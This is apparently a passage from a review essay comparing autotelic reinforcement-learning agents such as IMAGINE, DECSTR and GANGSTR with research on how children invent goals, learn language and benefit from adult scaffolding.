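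*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that people propose ideas and then check them, because researchers could watch them do it. In the study, 100 adults guessed what word somebody was spelling with a stack of lettered blocks, adding and withdrawing guesses as the stack grew. A model that proposed a few likely words and dropped those that no longer fit the builder's moves matched people's guesses slightly better than a model that weighed every possible word. However, participants were guessing another person's goal, not inventing their own.

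### What the goals of artificial agents leave out

Davidson and colleagues call the goals of autotelic agents "impoverished" because most are target positions or short descriptions and only a few involve steps that must happen in order.

The throwing game has a scoring rule, so a player who has already succeeded can still do better. An agent that receives 1 for success and 0 for failure has nothing left to improve once it succeeds every time, except perhaps its speed. People can clearly invent scores, but the bedroom study is poor evidence that they do so unprompted, because participants were told to. A child who tries to stack as many blocks as possible is a better example.

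Self-imposed constraints are rarer still in machines, and ordinary training discourages them. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the stickers, with a discount of 0.95 for each step. If the straight route takes 10 steps, it is worth $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If the spiral takes 60, it is worth about 0.05. The robot will learn to go straight unless the spiral is part of the goal. Engineers often write constraints into a goal for safety or efficiency, but an autotelic agent would need some reason to add the spiral to its own goal.

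People can also drop or change a goal partway through, and they can have reasons for doing so or for persisting. In the usual autotelic loop, the agent keeps the goal it has drawn until the end of the episode, whose length its designers fixed. It may choose a different goal next time, but it does not stop halfway because the game is dull, or move the bin closer because every throw misses. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's attachment to goals they have chosen, which often looks irrational, saves mental effort, protects them from distraction and keeps them going when no reward is in sight. An agent that reconsidered its goal at every step would lose those benefits.

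Judging whether a goal is worth having is the hardest of these abilities to give an agent. A robot that chose goals by its learning progress could improve steadily at throwing golf balls and placing blocks with nothing to indicate that the two make a poor game together. Davidson and colleagues suggest combining their human-likeness score with learning progress or novelty, and leave testing this in an agent to others. Such an agent might choose games that people would recognise as sensible, but its standard of what is sensible would come from 98 adults and the engineers who chose the 89 features, rather than from the agent itself.

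## Inventing goals by recombining words

IMAGINE, an agent from 2020, makes new goals by rearranging words, much as Davidson and colleagues' generator makes new games by rearranging pieces of program. Its designers, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), took the idea from a claim about children. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, they hold that children at play invent goals by recombining words. Language is compositional, meaning that the sense of a sentence follows from its words and how they fit together. A child who has fed the cat and washed her toy car can therefore say "feed the car", though she has never seen anyone do it, and then try it.

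Children certainly make new sentences from old ones, but psychologists have done much less research on whether those sentences give children new goals.

### How two-year-olds make new sentences

Lieven, Behrens and colleagues (2003), in *Early syntactic creativity*, traced one English-speaking girl's sentences back to things she had said before. They took the 295 utterances of more than one word that she produced in an hour of conversation just after her second birthday, and searched for earlier versions in six weeks of material, made up of five hours of recordings a week and a diary her mother kept. She had said 63 per cent of the utterances before, word for word. Of the new ones, 74 per cent differed from an earlier utterance by a single change, usually a different noun in the same slot, as when "more milk" becomes "more juice". The evidence comes from one hour of one child's speech, and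 five hours of recordings a week miss most of what a two-year-old says, so she had probably said some of the "new" utterances before.

Experiments with made-up words show that young children use new nouns more flexibly than new verbs. Tomasello and Olguin (1993), in *Twenty-three-month-old children have a grammatical category of noun*, taught four invented nouns to eight children aged 20 to 26 months during several weeks of play. Seven of the eight later used the nouns in roles they had not heard them in, for example using a noun for the one doing an action after hearing it only for the thing acted on. Olguin and Tomasello (1993), in *Twenty-five-month-old children do not have a grammatical category of verb*, taught eight invented verbs to children aged 22 to 25 months, who mostly kept to the sentence pattern they had heard. If that pattern left out one of the participants in the action,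 the children marked that participant correctly no more often than chance.

IMAGINE's most important substitution swaps one verb for another, but the studies of two-year-olds mainly support swapping nouns. The verb study is weaker evidence against swapping verbs than it might seem, because the children had trouble showing who did what to whom, and in IMAGINE's sentences the agent always performs the action.

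It is also uncertain whether words supply the ability to combine ideas or only express it. In *Early emerging combinatorial thought*, researchers taught infants that "mize" meant one thing and "padu" meant two. When the infants heard "padu duck", they looked longer at the pair of ducks than at one duck or two balls. The researchers conclude that infants can combine ideas in this way by the end of their first year. Dautriche (2026), in *The development of compositionality in language and thought*, dates the understanding of word combinations to the second year, but argues that the underlying operation, applying one idea to another, appears in the first. If so, a child might think of feeding a car without having the sentence for it. The ability is well established by about age four. Piantadosi and Aslin (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, found that children of three and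 a half to four and a half could predict the combined result of two new operations without training on the combination.

Words could still help such a child keep an odd idea in mind long enough to try it, or think of pairs that nothing in the room would bring to mind. But a child's ability to combine words does not show that words help in either way.

### From a new sentence to a new goal

The closest evidence comes from a small, old study. In *Comprehension of two-word instructions by children in the one-word stage*, Sachs and Truswell (1978) gave instructions such as "kiss duck" and "bang car" to twelve children aged 16 to 24 months who still spoke in single words. The children followed some of the instructions correctly, including unfamiliar ones such as "tickle book", so a new combination of words led to a new act. But an adult chose the words, so the children were taking on someone else's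 goal.

Infants treat words as clues to what other people will do. In *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* (Song, Baillargeon and Fisher, 2014), infants heard an invented word and then saw someone reach for one of two objects. When the word changed, twelve-month-olds took it as a sign that the person might now reach for the other object, while seven-month-olds ignored the change. The study concerns the goals that infants attribute to others and does not show a child telling herself something new and then pursuing it.

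The second anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the IMAGINE paper, raised the same doubt. The reviewer asked whether the works the paper cited showed that language influences how children explore, and called this "a very difficult claim to test" because children mature as they learn to speak. The reviewer added that children's commentary on their own activities would matter only if it changed how they carried out those activities.

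The published paper credits Vygotsky with realising that children use speech to generate new plans and goals, but the finding it cites, that children talk to themselves more when a task is harder, does not show that talk produces goals. The boy who redrew his streetcar as a wreck remains the best example of a child's words and goal changing together.

An experiment could separate the effects of language and maturity by teaching words to only some children. Researchers might show two-year-olds three new actions and six new toys, demonstrating only some of the eighteen possible pairings. Half the children would learn names for all the actions and toys, while the rest would see the same demonstrations and hear remarks that didn't name anything. If words help children invent goals, the first group should try more of the undemonstrated pairings when left to play.

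### Inside IMAGINE

IMAGINE learns in Playground, a flat, square, simulated world. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. They come in red, blue or green and in various sizes. The agent, drawn as a hand, can move, grasp an object and let it go. Animals grow if it brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent receives a list of numbers for each object rather than a picture. The numbers give the object's type, position, colour and size and whether the hand is holding it.

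A small grammar with three verbs produces sentences such as "go bottom left", "grasp any blue thing" and "grow green animal". They cover 256 achievable goals. A program stands in for a human social partner and describes what the agent has done, but it never mentions 64 of these goals, which the designers keep for testing. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent picks a goal sentence. The partner sets out a scene that contains the object the sentence names and, for a "grow" goal, something to feed it with. Random objects fill the remaining places.
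2. The agent acts for one episode.
3. The partner describes the result with every true sentence on its list, such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its known goals.
4. The agent trains its reward function to predict these descriptions. A sentence the partner used counts as an example of success, and a known goal it did not mention counts as a failure.
5. The agent trains its policy on stored attempts, including attempts relabelled by hindsight learning, with the learned reward function as judge.

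The partner never makes a mistake and, in the main experiments, comments on every episode, though Colas and colleagues also tried partners that spoke less.

The reward function examines one object at a time. It turns the goal sentence $g$ into a list of weights $\alpha^g$ between 0 and 1, one for each number describing an object. For object $i$, with description $s_i$, a network computes a score $r_i$ from the weighted description:

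$$r_i = \mathrm{NN}(s_i \odot \alpha^g), \qquad R(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i > 0.5 \text{ for any object } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number is multiplied by its own weight. The description $s_i$ also includes how the object has changed since the episode began. For a "grow" goal, the weights emphasize the change in the object's size, so the reward function has in effect learned that growing means getting bigger.

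### The substitution rule

Colas and colleagues took their method of inventing goals from construction grammar, the theory that children learn sentence patterns by imitation and then discover which words can replace one another in them. When two sentences the agent has heard differ by exactly one word, the method treats the differing words as interchangeable and swaps them in other sentences. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so the agent can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree".

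The rule takes no account of meaning, so it also produces goals that nobody can reach:

| Sentences heard | Words now interchangeable | Sentence changed | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red lion, grow red lion | grasp, grow | grasp green tree | grow green tree (possible) |
| grasp red lion, grow red lion | grasp, grow | grasp red lamp | grow red lamp (impossible) |
| grasp any cat, grasp red cat | any, red | grasp any blue thing | grasp red blue thing (nonsense) |

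Once the agent has heard all the partner's sentences, the rule yields 136 new ones, of which 56 are among the 64 test goals and 80 are impossible or nonsensical. Colas and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the new sentences are achievable goals, but the figure from their own counts is 41 per cent. The rule misses the other eight test goals because they all contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, and the rule can only rearrange words the agent has already heard. It would also produce goals that people would forbid as readily as it produces any others.

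When the agent may use imagined goals, it draws its next goal from them half the time and from the known goals otherwise. It judges its attempts at imagined goals using only the learned reward function, because the partner never comments on them.

### What the imagined goals added

Colas and colleagues trained ten agents with imagination and ten without, and measured how often they succeeded at the 64 test goals. They repeated the comparison with a policy that processes the whole scene at once instead of applying the same small network to each object and adding up the results.

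| Policy | With imagined goals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Processes objects one by one | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Takes in the whole scene at once | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Imagining goals produced a large gain with the object-by-object policy (p = 0.00005) and none with the whole-scene policy. Colas and colleagues conclude that imagination helps only a learner that can already transfer what it knows from one object to another. That is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it, because the whole-scene policy had a success rate of only 0.40 on the goals the partner had described, against 0.95 for the object-by-object policy. A learner that fails at most of the goals described to it would gain little from extra goals of any kind.

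The test goals were "unseen" only in that the partner never mentioned them. The agents with imagination had invented and practised 56 of the 64. A variant of the rule better tests whether practice carries over to other goals, because it discards half of the goals it would have imagined. Agents using this variant did about as well on the plant goals they had not imagined as on those they had, and better on both than agents without imagination. So practising "grow red cactus" seems to help with "grow blue tree".

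The other variants show which properties of the imagined goals matter:

| Goals the agent imagines | Test goals included | Gain on test goals |
|---|---|---|
| All those from the rule | 56 of 64 | Yes |
| A random half of those | About 28 of 64 | Yes |
| All those, with twice as many useless ones | 56 of 64 | Not significant |
| Only the test goals, with no useless ones | 64 of 64 | Yes, about the same as the rule |
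| Random strings of known words | Almost none | Not significant |

Imagining fewer of the right goals did little harm, but adding more useless ones removed the benefit. The control with random strings shows that the gain did not come from training on unfamiliar inputs, which can sometimes make a network more robust.

Colas and colleagues also counted "interesting interactions", such as bringing water to an object, whether or not the agent was trying to produce them. Agents that imagined half as many goals as those using the full rule produced more of the interactions in the test set. Colas and colleagues suggest that agents with fewer goals could practise each one more, and they recommend choosing among imagined goals by learning progress.

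### Learning to water plants

Most of the gain probably comes from learning how to grow plants. Of the 64 test goals, 44 are to grow a plant or, in four cases, a "living thing". The partner tells the agent about growing animals but never about growing plants. Before it imagines any goals, the agent treats a plant like an animal and brings it food or water equally often, so its expected success rate on plants is at most about half.

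Without imagination, the agents did very well on 12 of the other test goals, such as grasping a red tree after learning about red things and about trees, and failed on the eight flower goals. Full marks on the 12, half marks on the 44 plant goals and none on the eight would give an average of roughly (12 + 22) / 64, or 0.53, close to the 0.51 that Colas and colleagues measured. To reach 0.76 with the other scores unchanged, the agents would have to succeed at the plant goals about 83 per cent of the time.

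The agent imagines the goal "grow green tree" and tries it, sometimes with food and sometimes with water. The reward function has learned from examples with animals that growing means a change in size, so it gives a 1 only when the tree gets bigger, which happens only with water. Over many attempts, the policy shifts towards water. Nobody has told the agent that trees can grow or what makes them grow.

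The first NeurIPS reviewer explained the gain similarly. Judging whether a tree has grown is easier to generalise than knowing how to grow one, so the agent can use its judgement to train its behaviour. The reward function, which makes this judgement, was scored on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed successes and false ones. It scored 0.98 for described goals and 0.64 for test goals, although the flower goals lower the second figure.

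The partner also helped the agent. It said nothing about plants, but whenever the agent chose to grow one, the partner placed the necessary water in the scene.

### Feeding the furniture

The agents also carried food and water to sofas and lamps, because the word substitution that produces "grow green tree" also produces "grow red sofa". Colas and colleagues write that this "can echo the way a child may try to feed his doll". They count it as exploration because it is a sensible thing to try for an agent that has seen animals grow and has not yet learned that furniture does not. Agents that imagined only achievable goals did this no more than agents that imagined none.

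The agent's behaviour is sensible at first, but it is only loosely comparable to a child feeding a doll. The child is usually pretending and does not expect the doll to grow. The agent, which has no notion of pretending, tries to make the sofa bigger, fails, and keeps trying because it picks imagined goals without regard to its past success.

Toddlers make a mistake that is closer to the agent's. Between about eighteen months and two and a half years, some make "scale errors", in which they try to use miniature objects as if they were full-sized, for example by sitting on a doll's chair. Hagihara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2022) published records of these errors from 72 Japanese toddlers in *Data from "Object Labeling Activates Young Children's Scale Errors"*. The study behind these records found that naming the object brings out the errors in children who are just starting to learn verbs.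 The word seems to prompt an action that the object cannot support, much as "grow" leads the agent to take water to the sofa. These errors suggest that language can set off an action, but they do not show that children use language to invent one, because the toddlers are not combining words.

### How much a small grammar can show

The reviewers complained most often about the experiment's small scale. The second reviewer found the language "very constrained", with only 256 possible goals, and asked whether the method would work in BabyAI, an existing environment in which agents follow written instructions. The fourth reviewer asked whether each new setting would need its own grammar. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS called the environment "quite simplistic" and accepted the paper as a poster.

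Because the world was small, Colas and colleagues could list every goal the rule could produce and vary the list at will. They needed such a list to compare the rule with a perfect imagination. But a rule that swaps single words may do well only because the sentences are so regular. In ordinary English, "catch a ball" and "catch a cold" differ by one word, and swapping "ball" for "cold" in other sentences produces mostly nonsense. The experiment with extra useless goals suggests that such nonsense would matter, because doubling the useless goals wiped out the gain.

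The third reviewer objected to describing imagined goals as "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the range of what the agent has learned from. "Grow green tree" is a new sentence, but its words and pattern are familiar, so a good model of the sentences the agent has heard might well predict it. The objection matters because the 2020 paper presents imagination as a way to get beyond known effects. The agents did discover that plants grow, but they had already seen animals grow.

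Colas and colleagues tested whether recombining words into new goals helps their agent, IMAGINE. When they removed the recombination and kept the rest of the agent, it performed worse. When they replaced the recombined goals with random ones, the benefit disappeared. These experiments would have shown if recombination were useless to this agent.

The designers built in several other parts of the developmental story. They wrote the rule for substituting one word for another, so the agent does not discover it. They also gave the agent a world already divided into objects, citing research showing that infants perceive objects very early. Language is assumed too, because every version of the agent uses sentences as goals. A pair of symbols, one for the action and one for the object, could be recombined in the same way without being part of any language. To find out whether words contribute anything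 beyond such a code, researchers would need to train a second agent on the code and compare the two.

### Richer language since 2025

Colas and colleagues chose not to use a pre-trained language model because they wanted an agent with no prior knowledge of language or of what it could do in its world. The closest work since 2025 mostly starts from such a model. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that write their own goals entirely in ordinary language. This addresses the complaint about the tiny grammar and means engineers no longer need to write a substitution rule. But a language model's training text already includes the facts that trees need water and sofas don't grow, so sensible goals from such a model are poor evidence that recombining words can take a learner beyond what it has been told.

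*MAGELLAN* (2025) comes closer to repeating one of IMAGINE's results, since it relies on a language model's ability to transfer skill from practised goals to others with similar meanings. Its agent also selects goals, as Colas and colleagues had recommended, by estimating its learning progress on each goal in a large set. In Playground, an agent that did this accurately would soon stop pursuing impossible goals such as growing the sofa. However, *MAGELLAN* is about choosing among goals rather than inventing them, which was the subject of IMAGINE's experiments.

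*HERAKLES* (2025) describes an agent that turns each goal it masters into a single skill, which it can use as a step towards harder goals. Its designers call language a natural structure for generating new goals, because words combine and carry over to new cases. But they assume that some other mechanism supplies the goals and a reward function for each. *HERAKLES* therefore takes for granted what mattered most in IMAGINE, the learned reward function that made practice on an imagined goal worthwhile.

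*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) argues more directly against having an agent propose tasks before it has explored. In its system, a program called Alice explores and then writes instructions that match what it did. A second program, Bob, trains on these instructions paired with Alice's actions. Because the instructions are based on what happened, the system should produce few goals like "grow red lamp". IMAGINE proposed goals first, and 80 of its 136 sentences were useless.

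Describing goals only afterwards is also limiting, because Alice can write instructions only for things it has managed to do. IMAGINE was built to go beyond such experience, and it used both methods, with a partner describing outcomes after they happened and recombined sentences supplying goals beforehand. A fair comparison would test both methods in a world where some outcomes almost never happen by accident, and where no language model has been trained on text explaining how to bring them about.

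## Adult help, and whether goals come before words

IMAGINE learned to water plants partly because its partner put water within reach. Adults do something similar when they hand a child the blocks she needs and say what she has made. Vygotsky proposed the zone of proximal development because he objected to judging children only by what they manage alone. Two children with the same score may differ in how far they get with help. Designers of autotelic agents have written programs that play the adult's role, but they have tested only some kinds of help and taken others for granted.

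### Helping a child build a pyramid

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the word "scaffolding" to psychology in a 1976 study of how a tutor helped thirty children build a pyramid from blocks. Vygotsky never used the word. Sigaud and colleagues, who drew on the study for their checklist, report that the children first played with the blocks as they pleased. The tutor then had to interest them in building the pyramid, keep them working on it and stop them from giving up in frustration. Wood, Bruner and Ross thought that fitting help to a child requires a theory of both the task and the particular child.

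When the tutor demonstrated, the children imitated only actions they could already do fairly well, and none copied blindly. The tutor would take something a child had half managed and do it again more tidily, and the child could then copy that version. The children also understood the goal before they could achieve it. Similarly, IMAGINE could recognise that a tree had grown before it could make one grow.

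These observations describe how tutoring proceeds, but by themselves they do not show that help fitted to a child's ability works better than the same amount of help given without regard to it.

Adults can also help too early. In another study that Sigaud and colleagues cite, some children played with a toy before an adult demonstrated it, while others saw the demonstration first. Playing first let children develop their own interests, which an adult could then build on. Children who see the demonstration first may learn the adult's use for the toy and stop exploring. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that guided play, in which an adult steers what a child has already begun, teaches better than either instruction or free play alone.

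Colas and colleagues had IMAGINE's partner describe results instead of giving orders. They argue that parents teach language largely by describing and rarely give a command followed by a reward. This is a fair reason to prefer descriptions for teaching words. Descriptions fit less well with Vygotsky's account, in which the child internalizes instructions such as "do that first", or with the pyramid study, where the tutor had a definite goal for the child. Descriptions leave the learner freer to choose, but a partner that often mentions red doors and never mentions growing trees still makes some goals more likely than others.

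### When IMAGINE's partner falls silent

In IMAGINE, a partner sets out each scene, which Colas and colleagues present as a model of the zone of proximal development. The partner includes the objects the goal requires, so that the task is not too hard, and adds random objects, so that it is not too easy. But it takes account only of the goal, not of how well the agent is doing. It sets out the scene in the same way whether the goal is new or the agent has reached it many times, so this is not scaffolding as psychologists use the term.

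Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an agent trained without this help, though the help probably matters a great deal. If the three objects in each scene were drawn at random from the 32 types, a tree and water would appear together in only about one scene in 175, so an agent trying to grow a tree would make nearly all its attempts in scenes where that was impossible.

Colas and colleagues trained five agents that imagined goals on each of four reduced schedules of descriptions, and compared them with agents that received every description but did not imagine goals.

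| When the partner speaks | What it describes | Success on test goals, against agents with full descriptions and no imagination |
|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of episodes | Everything on its list that is true | About the same |
| The first 10% of episodes only | Everything on its list that is true | Significantly better |
| Every episode | One thing achieved and one not achieved | About the same |
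| Half of the episodes | One thing achieved and one not achieved | About the same |

Agents that imagined goals therefore did as well with a tenth of the commentary as other agents did with all of it. Giving that tenth at the start seemed to work better than spreading it out, although Colas and colleagues compared each schedule only with the agents that did not imagine goals, not with the other schedules. They liken the result to children needing less attention as they grow up.

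A simpler explanation is that early descriptions are more useful because they train the reward function the agent uses to judge its own practice. When the help came at the start, the reward function had all its examples after about 10,000 of roughly 100,000 training episodes, and could guide practice for the rest. When the help was spread out, the reward function had only a tenth of its examples by that point, and the last ones came too late to help much. Any learner that trains on its own judgements should benefit from judging well early, whether or not it resembles a child.

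The agent internalizes something in a limited sense, because at first the partner judges whether the agent has reached a goal, and later the agent does so itself. The experiment shows that the agent can keep improving after the partner stops commenting, which was not guaranteed. But the agent also learns to judge itself when the partner comments throughout, so comparing the schedules tests when to provide examples rather than whether self-judgement has to come from another person.

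Researchers could test fading help by comparing two partners that give the same number of descriptions. One would speak less as the agent succeeds more, and the other would leave at a fixed time, as the partner in IMAGINE did. If fitting the help to the learner matters, the agent should do better with the first partner.

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) compares training with and without scene-setting, which was not done for IMAGINE. Its agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm and three blocks. After the agent has explored alone for a while, its partner begins to arrange some of the scenes. The partner starts 21 per cent of episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9 per cent with a stack of three, and in half of all episodes it puts a block in the robot's gripper. Agents trained without this help did significantly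 worse in the final tests, where no agent received it.

Arranging the scene can help, at least with stacking blocks, which a robot seldom does by accident. But the partner uses the same percentages however well the agent is doing. The experiment therefore shows that starting near interesting situations helps, but it doesn't test whether having a partner who notices what the learner can do helps.

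### Suggesting the next goal

In *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), the partner does take account of what the agent has achieved. The agent, GANGSTR, works with five blocks. A goal consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, three for each of the ten pairs of blocks: whether the two are close together, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. About 70,000 combinations of these facts are physically possible.

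On its own, GANGSTR can choose only arrangements it has already come across. It keeps a map of these, with an estimate of how often it succeeds in getting from one to another, and it reaches difficult arrangements by way of easier ones. The partner has a map of every arrangement and a record of those the agent has found, so it can pick out an arrangement the agent has found that is one block-move away from one it hasn't.

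If GANGSTR has built a stack of three blocks but never a stack of four, the partner first suggests the stack of three. If the agent builds it, the partner suggests adding a fourth block. If the agent fails at that, it stores the pair of goals and may practise them later without the partner. Akakzia and colleagues call this rehearsal "internalization".

The experiment varied the share of episodes in which the partner made suggestions, from none to all, with five agents for each setting. Agents without a partner never discovered stacks of four or five. They came across some other difficult arrangements, such as two separate stacks of two, but did not learn to build them reliably. Suggestions in 0.1 per cent of episodes produced a significant improvement, and with 0.2 per cent the agents mastered all eleven classes of arrangement in the test. Agents with suggestions in 5 or 20 per cent of episodes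 learned faster than agents whose partner chose every goal.

Akakzia and colleagues also compared the partner with two ways for an agent to choose goals alone. An agent that favoured goals whose value it was unsure of did no better than one that chose at random. An agent that followed its learning progress did better but did not master everything. Such an agent can choose only among the goals it already has, whereas the partner can suggest new ones.

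This is a stronger test of social help than IMAGINE's, because the designers removed the help altogether and the agent could have managed without it. But the 0.2 per cent figure understates the help. Once GANGSTR has failed at a suggestion, it devotes about half of its own episodes to rehearsing stored suggestions, so one remark from the partner can lead to many attempts. When Akakzia and colleagues removed rehearsal, agents that received suggestions in 0.2 per cent of episodes struggled, while those that received them in 20 per cent still learned everything, but more slowly.

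The partner also has far more information than a human tutor could. It has a map of every possible arrangement and a perfect record of what the agent has found, and it gives its suggestions as lists of facts, which the agent understands at once. The main experiments vary how often the partner makes suggestions, but not how well they fit the agent. Comparing it with a partner that made as many suggestions, chosen at random from the arrangements the agent had not yet found, would test whether suggestions need to be just beyond the agent's reach. If the random partner worked as well, the benefit would come from hearing about new goals, not from those goals being in the agent's zone of proximal development.

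The help does resemble scaffolding in that it ends because the learner has progressed. When the partner made suggestions in 20 per cent of episodes, it ran out of them after about 30 per cent of the training, because the agent had by then found all the arrangements that led to new ones.

### What the checklist gives credit for

The checklist in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* has 19 items covering the learner, the tutor and the exchange between them. It gives IMAGINE full credit for five, DECSTR for four, and GANGSTR with its partner for eleven. These are some of the items that concern help:

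| Item | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor keeps the learner in the zone of proximal development | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Tutor has a model of the learner | No | No | Yes |
| Learner has a model of the tutor | No | No | Yes |
| Learner internalizes the tutor's help | No | No | Yes |
| Tutor demonstrates in order to teach | No | No | No |
| Learner is proficient in language | Partly | Partly | No |

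Several of the people who drew up the checklist also built the agents, and some of the marks are generous. GANGSTR stores goals that it failed to reach, but it is hard to see this as a model of the tutor, because it requires no idea of the partner's knowledge or intentions.

The marks for internalization are also odd. IMAGINE gets no marks, although it learns to judge its own attempts, while GANGSTR gets full marks for a list of things to practise. Neither agent learns to talk itself through a task, as children do in Vygotsky's account.

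Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that another difference from children is that GANGSTR immediately pursues whatever its partner suggests. The tutor in the pyramid study, by contrast, had to persuade children who had their own ideas about the blocks.

### Goals first, words later

Babies reach for a rattle or crawl to a cupboard long before they can say either word. IMAGINE cannot learn in this order because all its goals are sentences. Until its partner has described something, it has no meaningful goals and acts on random numbers instead. Akakzia and colleagues designed DECSTR partly to correct this, so that the agent would learn to pursue goals first and attach words to them later.

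DECSTR's goals are similar to GANGSTR's but, with only three blocks, consist of nine yes-or-no facts. Of the 512 possible combinations, the blocks can physically take 35. DECSTR discovers these as it plays and sorts them into five groups by how early it found them, since it tends to find easy arrangements first. It then chooses which group to practise by a rule that combines learning progress with room for improvement:

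$$P_i = \frac{(1-C_i)\,|LP_i|}{\sum_j (1-C_j)\,|LP_j|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the agent's recent success rate on group $i$, and $LP_i$ and $P_i$ are again the learning progress and the probability of choice. If two groups both have learning progress of 0.2, the one with a success rate of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1, and the one with a success rate of 0.9 gets 0.02. This way, DECSTR learned to reach all 35 arrangements without any language input.

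In the second stage, the partner watches the agent and describes one change in each attempt, using one of 102 simple sentences such as "get red above green". A network learns to turn a sentence into goals from 5,000 examples, each with a starting arrangement, a sentence and a final arrangement. Most sentences allow many results, about 17 on average from a given starting point. For example, "get red above green" does not specify where the blue block goes. If the agent fails at one matching arrangement, it can try another.

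To see whether this helped, Akakzia and colleagues trained a second agent directly on the sentences, with no separate stage for goals:

| Test | DECSTR | Agent trained directly on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a single instruction at the first try | 89% | 76% |
| Follows it within five tries | 99% | 76% |
| Instructions followed in a row before failing | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Different results from 50 repeats of one instruction | 17.1 | 4.2 |

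The last row covers only the instructions that the second agent could follow. It learned to move blocks together and apart but never to stack them, so trying again did not help. DECSTR could also follow instructions joined by "and", "or" and "not", and succeeded at 74 per cent of them on the first try and 94 per cent within five tries.

The comparison may be unfair because the paper reports training the second agent for 14,000 episodes, whereas DECSTR needed about 1.24 million to reach a 95 per cent success rate in its first stage. Unless the smaller figure is a misprint, the second agent may have failed at stacking because it had too little training.

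A third agent gives better evidence about what makes it easy to connect words to goals. It also learned its goals before words, but as exact positions for the three blocks, and it mastered all 35 arrangements faster than DECSTR, in about 708,000 episodes. When it then had to connect those goals with sentences, its network found at most 6 per cent of the arrangements that would have satisfied the kinds of instruction used in training, and none for new sentences. DECSTR's network found at least 90 per cent in every test. The two networks were trained with different error measures, which may account for some of the gap, but the gap is very large.

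Goals defined by relations such as "close" and "above" therefore suit words much better than goals defined by co-ordinates, because the sentences describe the same relations that the designers built into the goals. Akakzia and colleagues justify this choice by citing the psychologist Jean Mandler, who held that infants use such spatial concepts very early. If Mandler is right, children, like DECSTR, have the concept "above" before they learn the word. But if children acquire some of these concepts with the help of words, DECSTR starts with part of what it was meant to learn.

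DECSTR's designers did not test whether the order matters. They always taught goals first and introduced sentences only after the system had mastered every arrangement. They did not try the same goals and sentences in the opposite order or together, but they suggest studying what happens when both are learned at once, because in children the two overlap. A toddler hears people talk about blocks long before she learns the word "block", and she is still learning to stack them when she does.

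### Words before goals

Vygotsky held that thought and speech have separate roots, so that a baby solves small practical problems without words and babbles without using the sounds to think. DECSTR models the wordless problem-solving but not the babbling.

Agents built on language models, by contrast, can state a sensible goal from the start but may lack the ability to carry it out.

In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Peter Wallis of the Centre for Policy Modelling likens text completion to "primitive thinking". He argues that language models have not learned to reason about things and their relations, which children learn from adults in the zone of proximal development. He illustrates primitive thinking with a story about a villager who could not read. When asked which of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log belonged together, the villager insisted on including the log, because the tools could not build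 anything without wood. He grouped the objects by a job that needed doing, whereas a schoolchild would have grouped the hammer, saw and hatchet as tools.

Wallis thinks a model can play chess in this way. It completes a list of moves, and "Nf3" names an action, not a particular knight. To show how far this could go, he describes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way through a maze by remembering which of its own behaviours followed which. It has no map and no stated goal, and it favours the sequences that ended in eating last time.

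The robot shows that remembered sequences can produce behaviour that looks planned, but they may not be what produces a language model's chess. A network that receives only moves might still compute where the pieces stand, and researchers would have to examine its internal activity to find out. Wallis's chess example also comes from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model trained mainly to complete text. Developers now also train models on graded answers and written-out reasoning, so current models learn more than text completion. This training is teaching of a sort, although nobody adjusts it from moment to moment to suit the model's difficulties.

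His account of how adults teach is more persuasive. For example, a child called Amara wakes up and makes a noise like "duck". She may mean nothing by it, but her grandfather takes it as a request and they go to see the ducks. If this keeps happening, she learns that the noise leads to ducks, and only later that the word refers to them. The adult helps by treating the child as if she already meant something. IMAGINE's partner does something similar when it describes an accidental result and the agent takes the description as a goal. Unlike the agent, Amara can object if she wanted something else, and her grandfather will guess again.

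Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, develops the point with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A child fetches stones for a bricklayer who calls out "block!" or "slab!". She can learn which sound goes with which kind of carrying before she thinks of either word as a name. She may also learn that he usually asks for a pyramid after three blocks, and pick up a pyramid before he asks. The bricklayer assumes that she shares his plan for a tower, and by talking to her as if she does, he teaches her to think in terms of blocks and towers.

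In this story the child can pick up stones before she understands the words for them. Wallis argues that a system whose symbols stand for its own activities has no difficulty giving them meaning, and he extends the argument to language models. The argument works for the vacuum cleaner, whose symbols record what it did, but a language model's words mostly record what people did, and Wallis says that these models "do not pick up slabs and blocks". DECSTR, which moves blocks before it learns to connect sentences with them, is closer to his child than a language model is, although its language is limited to 102 sentences.

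## How children take on other people's goals and rules

A child who builds the tutor's pyramid or fetches slabs for a bricklayer is doing what somebody else wanted. Psychologists often say that she has internalized the goal, but the phrase covers several things. Suppose a girl sees her father put his cup on a coaster and puts hers on one too. She may only be copying the movement. She may have adopted his aim of keeping the table dry, in which case a folded napkin would work as well. She may have accepted a rule that cups belong on coasters, and scold an uncle who uses a napkin. Or she may want to follow the rule herself, and look for a coaster even when nobody else is at home.

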